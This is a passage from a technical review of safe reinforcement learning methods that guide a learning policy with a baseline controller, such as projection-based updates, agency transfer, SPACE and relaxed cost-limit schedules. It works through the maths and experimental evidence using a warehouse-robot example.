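$$\Big(1-\sum_i c_i\Big)g(\theta)+\sum_i c_i g_i+\frac{L}{2}\Big(\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2+\sum_i |c_i|\,\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert^2\Big)\le 0.$$

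The first two terms give a linear prediction of the new safety value from the measurements, and the last term allows for curvature. The search is over one coefficient per stored update, so its size doesn't depend on the number of network parameters.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot has a single constraint, its expected cost minus 25. The current value is $5-25=-20$. The ordinary gradient step would raise the expected cost to 45, which gives $+20$. If this step is the only one in store and $L\lVert\Delta\theta_1\rVert^2=8$, the condition becomes

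$$-20(1-c)+20c+4(c^2+c)\le 0,$$

and the largest permitted $c$ is about 0.44. The robot takes 44% of the step, and its predicted cost is 22.5. The update is safe, but it may use up 17.5 of the 20 points of margin at once.

### What the projection guarantees

Every policy in the sequence is safe by induction, because the first is the certified controller and each accepted update leads from one safe policy to another. The algorithm can always keep the current policy, so it never has to accept an unsafe update to continue. Cao, Borrelli and Joa also prove that, if the loss is smooth and bounded below, each nonzero projected step can reduce it.

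The proof assumes a deterministic system, a valid certificate for the controller and a correct curvature bound. The true bound is generally hard to compute for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it from past updates and increases the estimate whenever a candidate fails a test. In practice, safety therefore depends heavily on the tests.

The stability guarantee requires the conditions to hold at every state in the region, but the practical algorithm checks only selected safety-critical scenarios, so a policy could pass every test and still fail in a state that was not tested. The algorithm also has to test candidate policies before it knows whether they are safe. On real equipment, a candidate could cause a crash during its own test. The guarantee of safe training therefore covers only accepted policies, unless testing takes place in a simulator or on a sufficiently accurate model.

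The maximum radius limits each update but not the total distance from the controller, so many small updates can add up to a large correction. The network can then override the controller, so the controller offers little protection. Safety depends on whether the test scenarios still cover the states that the new policy visits. Scenarios chosen to fit the controller's usual routes could miss an aisle that the robot uses only under the faster new policy.

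### Two small experiments

The first experiment is a curve-fitting problem. The network has to match $\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 7x$ for inputs between −3 and 3 while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4. The target curve exceeds these limits, and the safe starting policy always outputs zero. The algorithm checked 64 evenly spaced inputs. The trained network matched the curve where the limits allowed and levelled off at them elsewhere, without violations. For comparison, Cao, Borrelli and Joa trained a network with a fixed penalty of weight 1 for violations. Its output broke the limits, even though training had access to the constraint's gradient, which the projection method does not use. A heavier penalty might have done better.

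The second experiment tests control of a body moving along a line. The position and velocity must each stay between −15 and 15, and the controller can push with a force of at most 1 in either direction. The network is trained to imitate an aggressive, noisy expert that fails to bring the body safely to rest from many starting states, so fully following the training objective would make the policy unsafe.

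The learned policy moved toward the expert's behaviour but could still reach the target from the states where the certified controller could. The expert failed from a substantial part of those states. Cao, Borrelli and Joa present these results as plots and compare the learned policy only with the controller and the expert, so they give no violation counts for comparison with another safe learning method. "Performance" here means resemblance to a bad expert, not better control.

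Both experiments support the claim that the projection can reject harmful updates. But neither involves learning from reward, where gradient estimates are noisier and exploration adds its own risk. The method is also limited to combinations of recent updates. If all of these lead toward the limit, learning may stall well short of a good policy. The researchers name this conservativeness as the main limitation.

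### The agency-transfer method

In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) have the learner and the baseline controller each propose an action, and the system carries out one of them instead of adding them together. By the end of training the learner acts alone, so the controller is no longer needed.

The learner acts if the critic's value for its proposed action is at least $\nu$ higher than the best value recorded so far in the episode. Otherwise, the learner acts with probability $p\lambda^k$ at step $k$ of the episode, and the controller acts the rest of the time.

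In the underwater vehicle task described below, training starts with $p=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.995$. The chance of a random handover is 80% at the first step and 6.5% after 500 steps. On average, random handovers alone give the learner control for about 160 of the 1,500 steps. Most of these steps come early, which leaves the controller time to recover from the learner's mistakes. Between episodes, a schedule raises $p$ and $\lambda$ until both reach 1 after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps.

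Dey and colleagues transferred control when the learner's actions agreed with the controller's. Here the transfer depends on the critic's value estimates, which is riskier if the critic overestimates the value of untried actions, as the navigation robot's first critic did.

Bolychev and colleagues prove that the mixture inherits the controller's ability to reach its goal. They assume that the controller reaches the goal from any state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, that the critic's values have an upper bound, and that $\lambda < 1$. Each handover triggered by the critic raises the record by at least $\nu$, so the upper bound allows only finitely many of them. The expected number of random handovers is at most $p/(1-\lambda)$. After some point only the controller acts, so the mixture also reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

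The proof requires episodes of unlimited length. With the paper's $\nu=0.01$, a critic whose values could rise by 100 within an episode would allow up to 10,000 handovers, but a real episode has only 1,500 steps. Bolychev and colleagues therefore call the theorem an interpretation of their results rather than a guarantee.

A further theorem covers the learner after the controller has gone. Let $\Delta$ be a bound on the expected largest distance between the path of the mixture and that of the learner alone. If the mixture settles within distance $d^*$ of the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the learner settles within $d^*+\delta$ with probability at least

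$$1-\varepsilon-\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\Delta=0.02$ and $\delta=0.2$, this gives a bound of 89%. If $\Delta$ is 0.2, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful only while the learner behaves much as it did when the controller was still correcting it, and estimating $\Delta$ requires running the learner without the controller's help.

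A controller can also reach the goal but behave unsafely on the way. The method imposes no safety constraint, and Bolychev and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee that constraints will be satisfied.

They tested it on two simulated tasks, with ten runs per method. An underwater vehicle has to reach a target at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone, which its baseline controller ignores. A wheeled robot has to reach a goal and can earn a large reward by collecting a moving treasure on the way. The table covers the last 300,000 training steps, after the controller was removed. In the "learned correction" rows, a network's output is added to a controller that stays in place. TD3 is another standard algorithm.

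| Policy | Vehicle: goal reached | Vehicle: greatest depth in zone | Robot: goal reached | Robot: treasure collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline controller | 100% | 0.54 | 100% | 17% |
| Agency transfer, TD3 | 99.2% | 0.010 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Learned correction, TD3 | 95.6% | 0.021 | 76% | 99.3% |
| TD3 from scratch | 76.4% | 0.015 | 32% | 99.9% |
| Agency transfer, SAC | 99.5% | 0.005 | 85% | 99.6% |
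| Learned correction, SAC | 99.1% | 0.012 | 67% | 98.9% |
| SAC from scratch | 90.3% | 0.007 | 11% | 99.8% |

The vehicle's controller was reliable but not safe, because it drives through the zone. The finished policy cut the average maximum depth in the zone by at least 98%. But relying on the controller early in training probably caused many violations, which the table doesn't count.

On the wheeled robot, the controller alone always reached the goal, but adding a learned correction made the robot less reliable. The policies with learned corrections missed the goal 24% and 33% of the time, compared with 6% and 15% for the agency-transfer policies, even though the controller was still running underneath. The reward for the treasure evidently led the corrections to override the controller's steering toward the goal.

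In further runs on the vehicle task, removing the controller earlier made the learner less reliable at reaching the goal. Even on the late schedule, the success rate fell slightly near the end of training, when the controller no longer acted often enough to correct the learner's occasional mistakes.

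## Letting the policy move away from the baseline under a fixed cost limit

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) presents SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), an algorithm that keeps the policy inside a region around a baseline policy. SPACE widens the region when cost has risen or reward has fallen, whereas a fixed schedule loosens the constraint regardless of how the policy performs. The cost limit stays the same throughout training.

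SPACE has no cloning stage. The policy starts as an untrained network, because Yang and colleagues assume that the baseline's weights may be unavailable or may not fit the new network. The policy therefore has to move toward the baseline during training before it can move away. Unlike the recipe's cautious controller, the baseline may also exceed the cost limit.

### The three steps of an update

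SPACE measures the distance between a policy $\pi$ and the baseline $\pi_B$ by adding up the KL divergence between their action probabilities over an episode:

$$J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_B(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The region at update $k$ contains every policy with $J_D(\pi)\le h_k$. Each update then has three steps:

1. Improve the reward. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward within the trust region, which is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$. In most of the experiments $\delta$ was 0.0001.
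2. Project onto the region around the baseline. If the new policy lies outside the region, replace it with the closest policy inside.
3. Project onto the cost limit. If the predicted cost exceeds $d$, replace the policy with the closest one whose predicted cost does not.

The cost projection comes last so that the limit takes priority over closeness to the baseline. Steps 1 and 3 come from PCPO, which Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. PCPO does not use a baseline. Its update is simple but, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, enforces the limit only after the reward step.

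Exact projections would take too long for a neural network. SPACE therefore uses straight-line approximations of reward, distance and cost near the current parameters $\theta_k$, which reduce the three steps to one formula:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+u\,F^{-1}g_R-p\,L^{-1}g_D-q\,L^{-1}g_C.$$

Here $g_R$, $g_D$ and $g_C$ are the gradients of reward, distance and cost. The matrix $F$ measures how strongly each parameter change affects the action probabilities, and $L$ is either $F$ or the identity matrix. The number $u$ sets the length of the reward step. The numbers $p$ and $q$ are zero if that step stays within the region and the cost limit. Otherwise, they are just large enough to correct the excess.

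To save computation, this formula calculates both corrections from the result of step 1 and adds them, so the cost correction ignores the effect of moving toward the baseline. Suppose step 1 gives the warehouse robot a predicted cost of 28, and the move toward a reckless baseline adds 4. The cost correction removes only the 3 points by which step 1 exceeded the limit of 25, leaving a predicted cost of 29. Projecting in sequence, as the three steps do, would have removed all 7. The error is harmless with a cautious baseline, because a move that lowers the cost by 4 would leave a predicted cost of 21.

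### When the region widens

Yang and colleagues start with a small region and widen it after update $k$ if either of two things has happened:

- Expected cost has risen since the previous update. The region may then contain no policy that meets the limit, and widening it helps to bring one in.
- Expected reward has fallen. The policy may then need more room to find something better than the baseline.

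The new size is

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+v\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)^2,$$

with $v=10$ in their implementation. The region never shrinks.

Because the difference between the expected cost and the limit is squared, a policy far below the limit gets as much extra room as one equally far above it. Suppose the speeds of the warehouse robot and its baseline both have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, and the region starts at $h_0=5$. Over 1,000 steps, their mean speeds can then differ by a constant 0.01 metres per second. If reward dips once while the expected cost is 5, the region grows by $10\times(5-25)^2=4{,}000$, and the allowed difference in speed rises to 0.28. The robot could then pass the doorway at a mean speed of 0.88 instead of 0.6, close to the danger threshold of 0.9. At an expected cost of 24, the same dip would add only 10 to the region, and the allowed difference would be less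 than 0.02.

The rule therefore lets the policy move away from the baseline fastest when its safety margin is largest. After that, only the cost projection meaningfully restrains the policy, and it has no effect until predicted cost reaches 25.

Letting the policy move further from the baseline when cost rises also suits reckless baselines better than cautious ones. Staying close to a reckless baseline may be raising the cost. But if the warehouse robot's expected cost rises from 5 to 20, its cautious controller is probably the safest guide available, and the rule lets the robot move further away from it.

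Noise can also widen the region. Once learning levels off, the cost and reward estimates are each about as likely to rise as to fall between updates. If they vary independently, at least one of the two conditions for widening the region holds about three-quarters of the time. The region widens by a small amount only if the policy's cost is near the limit.

### What the proofs cover

The formula for the new size comes from a lemma. It states that if

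$$h_{k+1}\ge h_k+O\big((J_C(\pi_k)-d)^2\big),$$

then the enlarged region contains at least one policy that meets the cost limit and also reaches the boundary of the safe set, where expected cost is exactly $d$. Policies on that boundary have a safety margin of zero, so the lemma is about giving the learner access to the whole margin, not about preserving any of it.

The proof starts from the fact that two policies with very different costs must also choose actions differently. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest expected change in future cost from switching policies in any state, then the average KL divergence between the current policy and one on the boundary is at least

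$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^4\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)^2}{2\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An identity relating the distances between three probability distributions then turns this into a statement about the boundary policy's distance from the baseline, with an added term that depends on the three policies' relative positions.

But the argument shows only that a region must grow by at least some amount to reach the boundary, whereas the lemma requires that growing by this amount is enough. A sufficiently large constant would guarantee that it is, and Yang and colleagues note that the exact size could be found with more computation. They use 10 instead. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the factor in the bound is about five billionths, so the 10 clearly does not come from the bound. The experiments did not discount costs, which makes $\gamma=1$ and the factor zero.

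The algorithm may not find a safe policy even if the region contains one. Yang and colleagues also prove that SPACE converges to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a stationary point, where no small permitted change improves the reward, in a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the tolerance can therefore take four times as many updates. The proof covers a simplified problem in which the region and the safe set are both convex, meaning that a straight line between any two parameter settings in a set stays within that set. Neural network policies don't generally satisfy this. The proof also assumes a bound on the size of both sets, which Yang and colleagues concede is too strong in practice, and the theorem doesn't bound violations during the updates.

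The nearest thing to a bound on training violations is a theorem about PCPO. Yang and colleagues prove that if the current policy meets the limit, an exact PCPO update with the KL projection gives a policy with

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta=0.0001$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem allows the new policy to exceed the limit by up to 14. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller would only reduce this to 1.4. The allowed excess is larger if the current policy already violates the limit. The theorem doesn't cover SPACE's extra projection or the linear approximations that both algorithms use.

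In SPACE, the agent still violates the constraint while it learns, which Yang and colleagues list as a deficiency in the appendix. The paper says the method's third step ensures that the policy meets the constraint at every iteration, which would be true if the projection were exact and the cost estimates perfect. Other methods control the policy more strictly. Cao and colleagues project each update into a local safe region, which they estimate from test runs and smoothness bounds, and *SPoRt* (2025) limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under a base policy.

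### Control, traffic and driving experiments

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on simulated tasks, with five runs of each. In the gather and circle tasks, the agent was either a moving point or a four-legged "ant" robot.

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Collecting red apples | 0.5 (point), 0.2 (ant) |
| Circle | Moving fast around a wide circle | Leaving a strip narrower than the circle | 5 |
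| Grid | High traffic speeds | Keeping a light red for over 7 seconds | 0 |
| Bottleneck | Getting vehicles through a merge | Keeping human drivers slow for over 10 seconds | 0 |
| Car racing | Covering the track | Using the brakes | 5 |

Only some of these costs measure something like danger. Yang and colleagues classify the traffic constraints as fairness constraints, and the brake limit is meant to keep the ride smooth.

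For car racing, the baseline came from a person who played the game for 20 minutes. The player was instructed to stay in the lane but didn't know about the brake limit. Yang and colleagues then trained a policy on the recordings with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from stored experience. This policy drove poorly, with a reward of about 5. For the other tasks, they trained the baselines with a safe reinforcement learning algorithm.

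The experiments compared SPACE with PCPO, which had no baseline to learn from, and with four methods that add an imitation term to the objective. Two build on PCPO and two on CPO, an older algorithm that improves reward and enforces an approximate cost limit in a single optimisation. For each algorithm, one version keeps the imitation weight constant and the other changes it over time.

SPACE had 10 times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward on average. Its advantage over the strongest alternative was smaller. In car racing, SPACE had a third as many violations as PCPO by the time each reached a reward of 40. On bottleneck and car racing, its reward was at least 10% higher than the best alternative's. Across the two traffic tasks and car racing, it met the cost limit at least twice as fast as the other methods and was the only one to meet it in every case. On the grid task, it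 earned less reward than some of the other methods, but those methods exceeded the cost limit.

Yang and colleagues report violations as learning curves, without a table of counts, so a reader cannot easily check how much the weaker competing methods contribute to the factor of 10. For each task, they also reported the better of the two versions of the projection. In the point gather task, measuring closeness by KL divergence gave 25% more reward than measuring it by parameter changes, but measuring it by parameter changes worked better in the traffic tasks.

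In the car racing runs, the policy moved away from the human baseline as intended. Its distance from the baseline fell at first, then rose as the policy learned to drive better than the player did in the recordings. In the traffic tasks, the distance fell throughout training, so the policy never had to move far from its baseline.

To test whether the widening rule was necessary, Yang and colleagues ran SPACE with a region of fixed size. The widening version earned 2.3 times as much reward on the ant circle task, but widening made no difference on point gather. Starting sizes of 1, 5 and 25 gave similar average results in the two tasks tested, but in car racing the reward varied six times as much between runs when the starting size was 1 as when it was 25. They suggest that a small region far from the current policy makes the approximate projection inaccurate, which causes the policy to zigzag.

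### The case against pretraining and fading penalties

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for not simply pretraining on the baseline and then continuing with reinforcement learning. First, this approach doesn't guarantee that each learning episode meets the constraint. Second, the pretrained policy may have low entropy, almost always picking the same action in a given state, and may never explore. If the warehouse robot copies a speed of 0.6 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.01, then 0.7 is 10 standard deviations away, and the robot will practically never try it, however much reward it would bring.

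The experiments support the argument about exploration much better than the one about safety. In the pretraining runs, the agent imitated the baseline until it earned about the same reward, then trained on reward. On point circle, ant gather and ant circle, it seldom improved after that, but it satisfied the cost constraint. On point gather, it matched the baseline's reward without exceeding it. Pretraining led to more violations than SPACE only in car racing, where it eventually reached the same reward. An operator who cares more about the controller's safety record than about speed might reasonably prefer the pretrained policy on three of these five tasks.

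Yang and colleagues object to a fading penalty because the baseline loses its influence even if it is still useful, whereas SPACE lets the baseline influence the policy late in training. With a constant penalty, the baseline can have too much influence. In car racing, the constant-weight methods moved steadily closer to the human baseline, and their reward suffered.

The evidence against fading is weaker. In the main results, the methods with changing weights improved slowly and broke the constraint more often than SPACE. But Yang and colleagues report in the appendix that these methods did about as well as SPACE or slightly better on the point and ant tasks, in both reward and cost. In car racing, the CPO version failed to improve and the PCPO version did better.

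It is also unclear how far the weights faded. The paper gives the rule as $w_{k+1}=w_k^{b}$ with $b$ between 0 and 1, which moves any positive weight toward 1 instead of 0. With $b=0.9$, for example, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.54. The paper also sets the weight to 1, which this rule would never change. The code may have used a different formula, but as described, the experiment doesn't test a penalty that fades away, such as the linear one that Cho and colleagues used.

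### Baselines that break the constraint

The project page for SPACE, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, illustrates the problem with two driving instructors. A former racing driver teaches fast but dangerous habits, and a former school bus driver teaches safe but inefficient ones. The learner has its own risk limit, which neither instructor was following.

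Suppose the warehouse robot's only available baseline is a racing driver of this kind, with an expected cost of 60 against a limit of 25, which gives a margin of −35. Every policy in a small region around it might have an expected cost between 50 and 70. No policy in that region would then meet the limit, so the two projections would move the policy in opposite directions until the region had widened enough. The learner inherits no safety margin from this baseline, so the important measure is the number of violations before its own margin becomes positive.

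A policy can still learn useful things from an unsafe baseline, such as where the goods are and which routes lead there, even if the baseline takes corners too fast. On the traffic grid, the baseline broke the constraint, yet SPACE still met the limit sooner by learning from it.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the gather and circle tasks by training SPACE with a safe baseline, whose cost was close to zero, and with an aggressive one, whose cost was above the limit. SPACE met the limit with both. In the two point tasks, the untrained policy started above the limit, and the safe baseline helped bring its cost down quickly. In the two ant tasks, the untrained policy started below the limit. On ant gather, reward rose faster with the aggressive baseline at around 200 updates, but the final reward was the same with either baseline on both ant tasks.

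Yang and colleagues attribute this last result to the widening region, which leaves the baseline with little influence by the end. This is reassuring if the baseline is reckless, but a cautious baseline's caution fades too, and the finished policy's margin then depends mainly on the reward step and the cost limit. The experimental results don't include how much of the safe baseline's margin was left.

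### Later work

When SPACE's lead author and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot, they used a different approach, in which a separate recovery policy takes control near danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods such as CPO and PCPO violate constraints during learning, especially early on, when an untrained network explores at random. In simulation, PCPO achieved only moderate reward and safety. The researchers left the comparison methods out of the real-robot experiments because those methods could not collect even 10 trajectories without a fall. They did not test SPACE, but it shares PCPO's cost projection and also starts from an untrained network.

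*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), from a separate group, also uses safety to adjust how closely the learner follows the baseline, but in the opposite direction from SPACE. Its baseline, the guide, has already learned to avoid danger in a controlled setting. The method sets the imitation weight equal to the Lagrange multiplier, so the learner follows the guide more closely when the learner's cost is too high and less closely once it is safe. This rule suits a cautious warehouse controller better than SPACE's does.

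On robot navigation tasks from Safety Gym, this adaptive weight helped the learner improve faster than a constant weight or one that fell linearly. The weight made no difference to safety during training, but the guide could also take over after the first unsafe step of an episode, which may have hidden any effect. When the learner chose every action itself, it broke the constraint early in training despite the imitation term, though it eventually became safe.

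## Starting with a relaxed cost limit and tightening it

SPACE changes how far the policy may move from its baseline but keeps the cost limit fixed. Other methods start with a lenient limit and tighten it, which permits more unsafe behaviour early in training than at the end. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) therefore use this approach only when training is safer than deployment. Their example is a rescue worker who can survive only 3 minutes in freezing water but can practise for 15 minutes in warmer water. Similarly, an agent that trains in an accurate simulator can exceed the limit it must meet in deployment.

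### Weighting rewards by expected cost

Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), which Zhang and Guo (2025) introduced in *Safety Modulation*, uses a tightening limit but no Lagrange multiplier. It multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on how much cost the episode is heading for. The estimate, $\hat C_t$, is the cost so far in the episode plus a cost critic's prediction of the cost still to come. The weight is

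$$f(\hat C_t)=\frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\Big(1-b^{\,\hat C_t-d}\Big),$$

with $b=3$ in the main experiments. For a limit of 25, the weight is 0.89 at an estimated cost of 23, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25, −2 at 26 and −242 at 30. The agent therefore keeps nearly all of its reward until it is very close to the limit. Beyond the limit, earning more reward counts heavily against it.

The method assumes that rewards are positive. In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, a robot gets negative reward for moving away from its goal, and a negative weight makes that reward positive. A robot over the cost limit would therefore learn to move away from its goal, whether or not doing so is safe.

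The critic also gives little weight to distant costs, because it discounts future cost by 1% per step. A robot that takes an unsafe step 5% of the time would accumulate a cost of 50 in a 1,000-step episode, but at the start an accurate critic would predict a discounted cost of only about 5. The estimate would reach 25 after about 400 steps, so the robot would keep almost its full reward until shortly before then. Zhang and Guo also penalise large predictions to stop the critic from overestimating risk, which makes it more likely to underestimate risk.

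### The schedule

SMPO replaces $d$ in the weight with a working limit that depends on the training epoch $e$:

$$d'_e=\Big(\eta-(\eta-1)\frac{\min(e,\,e_{\max})}{e_{\max}}\Big)\,d.$$

The cost limit starts at $\eta d$, where $d$ is its final value, and falls linearly to $d$ at epoch $e_{\max}$. Zhang and Guo use $\eta=2$, $e_{\max}=50$ and $d=25$, so the limit is 50 at the start, 37.5 at epoch 25 and 25 from epoch 50 onward. Each epoch has 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, and training lasts 10 million steps, so the relaxed period takes up the first 15% of training.

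Over those 1,500 episodes, the working limit averages 12.75 above the final limit of 25. The schedule therefore permits about 57,000 units of cost, compared with 37,500 if the final limit applied throughout. The old warehouse controller would incur 7,500. The extra 19,000 or so units are less than 8% of the 250,000 that an agent exactly at the final limit would incur over the whole run, but they all fall early in training. An untrained agent can also exceed the working limit, so the actual cost may be higher still.

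The cost limit falls smoothly, but the penalty for a given behaviour appears suddenly because the weight changes sharply near the limit. An episode heading for a cost of 40 earns full reward at the start of training. Its weight is still 0.67 at epoch 18, then falls to zero at epoch 20 and −8 at epoch 24.

### Reasons for relaxing, and the evidence

Zhang and Guo relax the limit because the critic is inaccurate early in training and may penalise harmless behaviour. They also want the agent to explore before it prioritises safety, because otherwise it may settle on overly cautious behaviour that satisfies the limit but accomplishes little.

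The SMPO experiments used six Safety Gym tasks, in which a point or car robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes an object. SMPO kept average cost close to the limit of 25, so the finished policies had a safety margin of about zero. It earned more reward than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary PPO and CPO earned more on some tasks but were far over the limit.

To test the schedule, Zhang and Guo trained SMPO with the limit fixed at 25 from the start. On PointGoal1, this version earned much less reward early in training. On PointGoal2, which has more hazards, it earned significantly less, and its results varied more between runs. They conclude that without a relaxed period, an agent can sometimes fail to learn an effective policy.

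Each result averages only three runs, so a single failed run could account for much of the gap on PointGoal2. The safety measure is average cost per episode, plotted during training. It doesn't show how many episodes exceeded the limit, and Zhang and Guo do not total the extra unsafe steps that the relaxed period caused. The experiment supports the claim that relaxing the limit improves reward, but it provides little evidence about how much it increases violations during training. It also compares only one schedule with no schedule, so it can't show whether a starting limit of 30 would have worked as well as 50.

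### When a strict limit traps the agent

Shperberg and colleagues give a simpler example of an agent settling on timid behaviour. In their grid world, the agent must cross at least five river tiles to reach a goal, and the cost limit is exactly five tiles. Both CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier learned to stay at the starting point, which incurs no cost but earns no reward. When the limit started higher and tightened to five, both learned to cross.

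Their method, CLiC (Cost-Limit Curriculum), can add such a schedule to any constrained algorithm. It comes with three fixed schedules. For a limit that falls from 50 to 25, they give the following values:

| Share of training completed | Linear | Cosine | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 48.1 | 41.3 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| 75% | 31.3 | 34.6 | 29.1 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

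The cosine schedule keeps the cost limit relaxed the longest. Over 1,500 episodes, it allows about 24,000 units of cost above the final limit, compared with about 16,000 for the exponential schedule.

For CPO with the linear schedule, Shperberg and colleagues also bound the total cost of training. If training lasts $B$ episodes and the limit falls from $d_{\text{train}}$ to $d$, the total is at most

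$$\frac{B\,(d_{\text{train}}+d)}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{B}\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_k}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term is the total cost that the schedule permits. For a limit that falls from 50 to 25 over 1,500 episodes, this is 56,250. The second term adds up how far each policy may overshoot its limit, in the same form as the PCPO bound. With the values used for PCPO, an overshoot of 14 per policy would add 21,000. The proof also assumes that every update finds a policy that meets the current limit. A falling limit makes this harder, because a policy that met the previous limit may already exceed the next one.

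In an earlier extended abstract with the same title, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023) describe three weaknesses of fixed schedules. The limit may be so far above the agent's actual cost that it has no effect, which wastes training time. It may also keep changing before the agent has learned a stable policy. And the agent may finish training without meeting the final limit.

Their dynamic version waits until both reward and cost have levelled off over a window of recent episodes before it tightens the limit. If the agent's cost is above the current limit, the method adds noise to the policy to help the agent escape. In a Safety Gym task where a car robot presses buttons, they relaxed the limit for the first 95% of 10 million steps and enforced the final limit for the rest. All the schedules led to higher reward than plain CPO at similar cost, and the dynamic one did best. However, a cost similar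 to plain CPO's doesn't mean that the policies met the limit.

### Relaxing the limit to reduce training violations

A relaxed limit can also make training safer if the agent starts out unsafe. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports that forcing cost down to the limit immediately makes the multiplier change abruptly, which leads to overshoot and repeated violations. Its working limit therefore starts at the current policy's own cost, $C_0$, and moves smoothly to $d$. If the cost isn't already rising or falling at the start, the working limit at time $t$ is

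$$r(t)=d+(C_0-d)\,(1+ct)\,e^{-ct},$$

where $c$ sets the speed. From a starting cost of 65 and with $c=0.1$, the limit falls to about 54 at time 10, 41 at time 20 and 27 at time 50.

In a task where a simulated racing car drives to goals, removing this schedule raised the violation rate during training from 33% to 65% and the average cost from 21 to 36. With PPO, tightening the limit rapidly lost almost all of the schedule's benefit. The violation rate was 33–34% for $c$ between 0.05 and 0.1 but 63% for $c=0.25$. With TRPO, the violation rate varied less, between 29% and 41%.

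Unlike SMPO's ablation, these results measure training violations, and they suggest that relaxing the limit need not increase them. The policy would have exceeded a strict limit anyway, and a gradual schedule kept the multiplier from causing more violations. But violations remained common. With PPO and $c=0.1$, they occurred in about a third of training, and still in about a fifth when the multiplier responded less strongly to cost above the working limit.

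Some algorithms need a relaxed limit to start. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) trains controllers for legged robots with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as cost approaches the limit. Because the barrier is undefined for a policy already over the limit, the method widens the limit according to the current policy's performance. The steep barrier then pushes the policy back toward the intended limit. A clone that starts safely below the intended limit would not need the wider one.

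### Imitating the good episodes of a relaxed policy

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) tightens the cost limit in a single step, from 28 to 18. Its method, SIM, first trains a policy with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier under the limit of 28. It then sorts the policy's episodes into good ones, which cost at most 18 and earn at least a threshold reward, and bad ones, which cost more than 18 or earn too little. A classifier learns to distinguish actions in bad episodes from those in good episodes and in the current policy's behaviour. SIM uses the classifier's output to move the policy away from the bad episodes, then sorts the new episodes in the same way.

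The relaxed limit produces more high-reward episodes, and some still meet the strict limit. If the relaxed limit is too lenient, hardly any will. Suppose episode costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. About 16% of episodes have a cost of 18 or less when the average is 28, but only about one in 75,000 does when the average is 60. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that SIM fails when acceptable episodes are too hard to generate.

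In their experiments on six Safety Gym tasks, with six runs of each, SIM earned the most reward of any method that met the limit. It earned less when its starting policy was pretrained for 10 or 20 million steps instead of 30 million, but still more than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Pretraining for 30 million steps takes 30,000 episodes, and a limit of 28 permits 10 units of cost above the final limit in each. The total of 300,000 extra units is about 16 times what SMPO's schedule allows.

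Hoang and colleagues also tried plain behavioural cloning of the good episodes on two tasks. The clones earned the highest reward of all the methods compared but broke the cost constraint, even though every episode they copied had met the limit. Adding a term that discouraged the actions in bad episodes produced policies that either earned little reward or were unsafe.

Copying errors are one likely cause, and luck may be another. For example, a warehouse robot trained under a relaxed cost limit might speed past a doorway in every episode. The doorway is empty in 40% of episodes, and the cost is 10. In the rest, someone is there and the cost is 40, so the average is 28. Selecting the low-cost episodes keeps only those with an empty doorway. The robot still speeds in these episodes, so even a perfect clone would speed and have an expected cost of 28.

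SIM's theory avoids this problem by assuming a policy that never produces a bad episode but reproduces the good ones in their original proportions. Hoang and colleagues concede that such a policy may not exist. Cloning only a controller's safe episodes doesn't guarantee a safe clone. In practice, SIM has an advantage over cloning because it keeps running the new policy and sorting the results, so it can detect that speeding past the doorway is also common in bad episodes.

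### A penalty that rises with cost

IP3O (Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization) keeps the limit fixed and makes the penalty rise with cost, however long training has lasted. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) describe it in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Let $x$ be the policy's predicted cost minus the limit. The penalty is a fixed factor times

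$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

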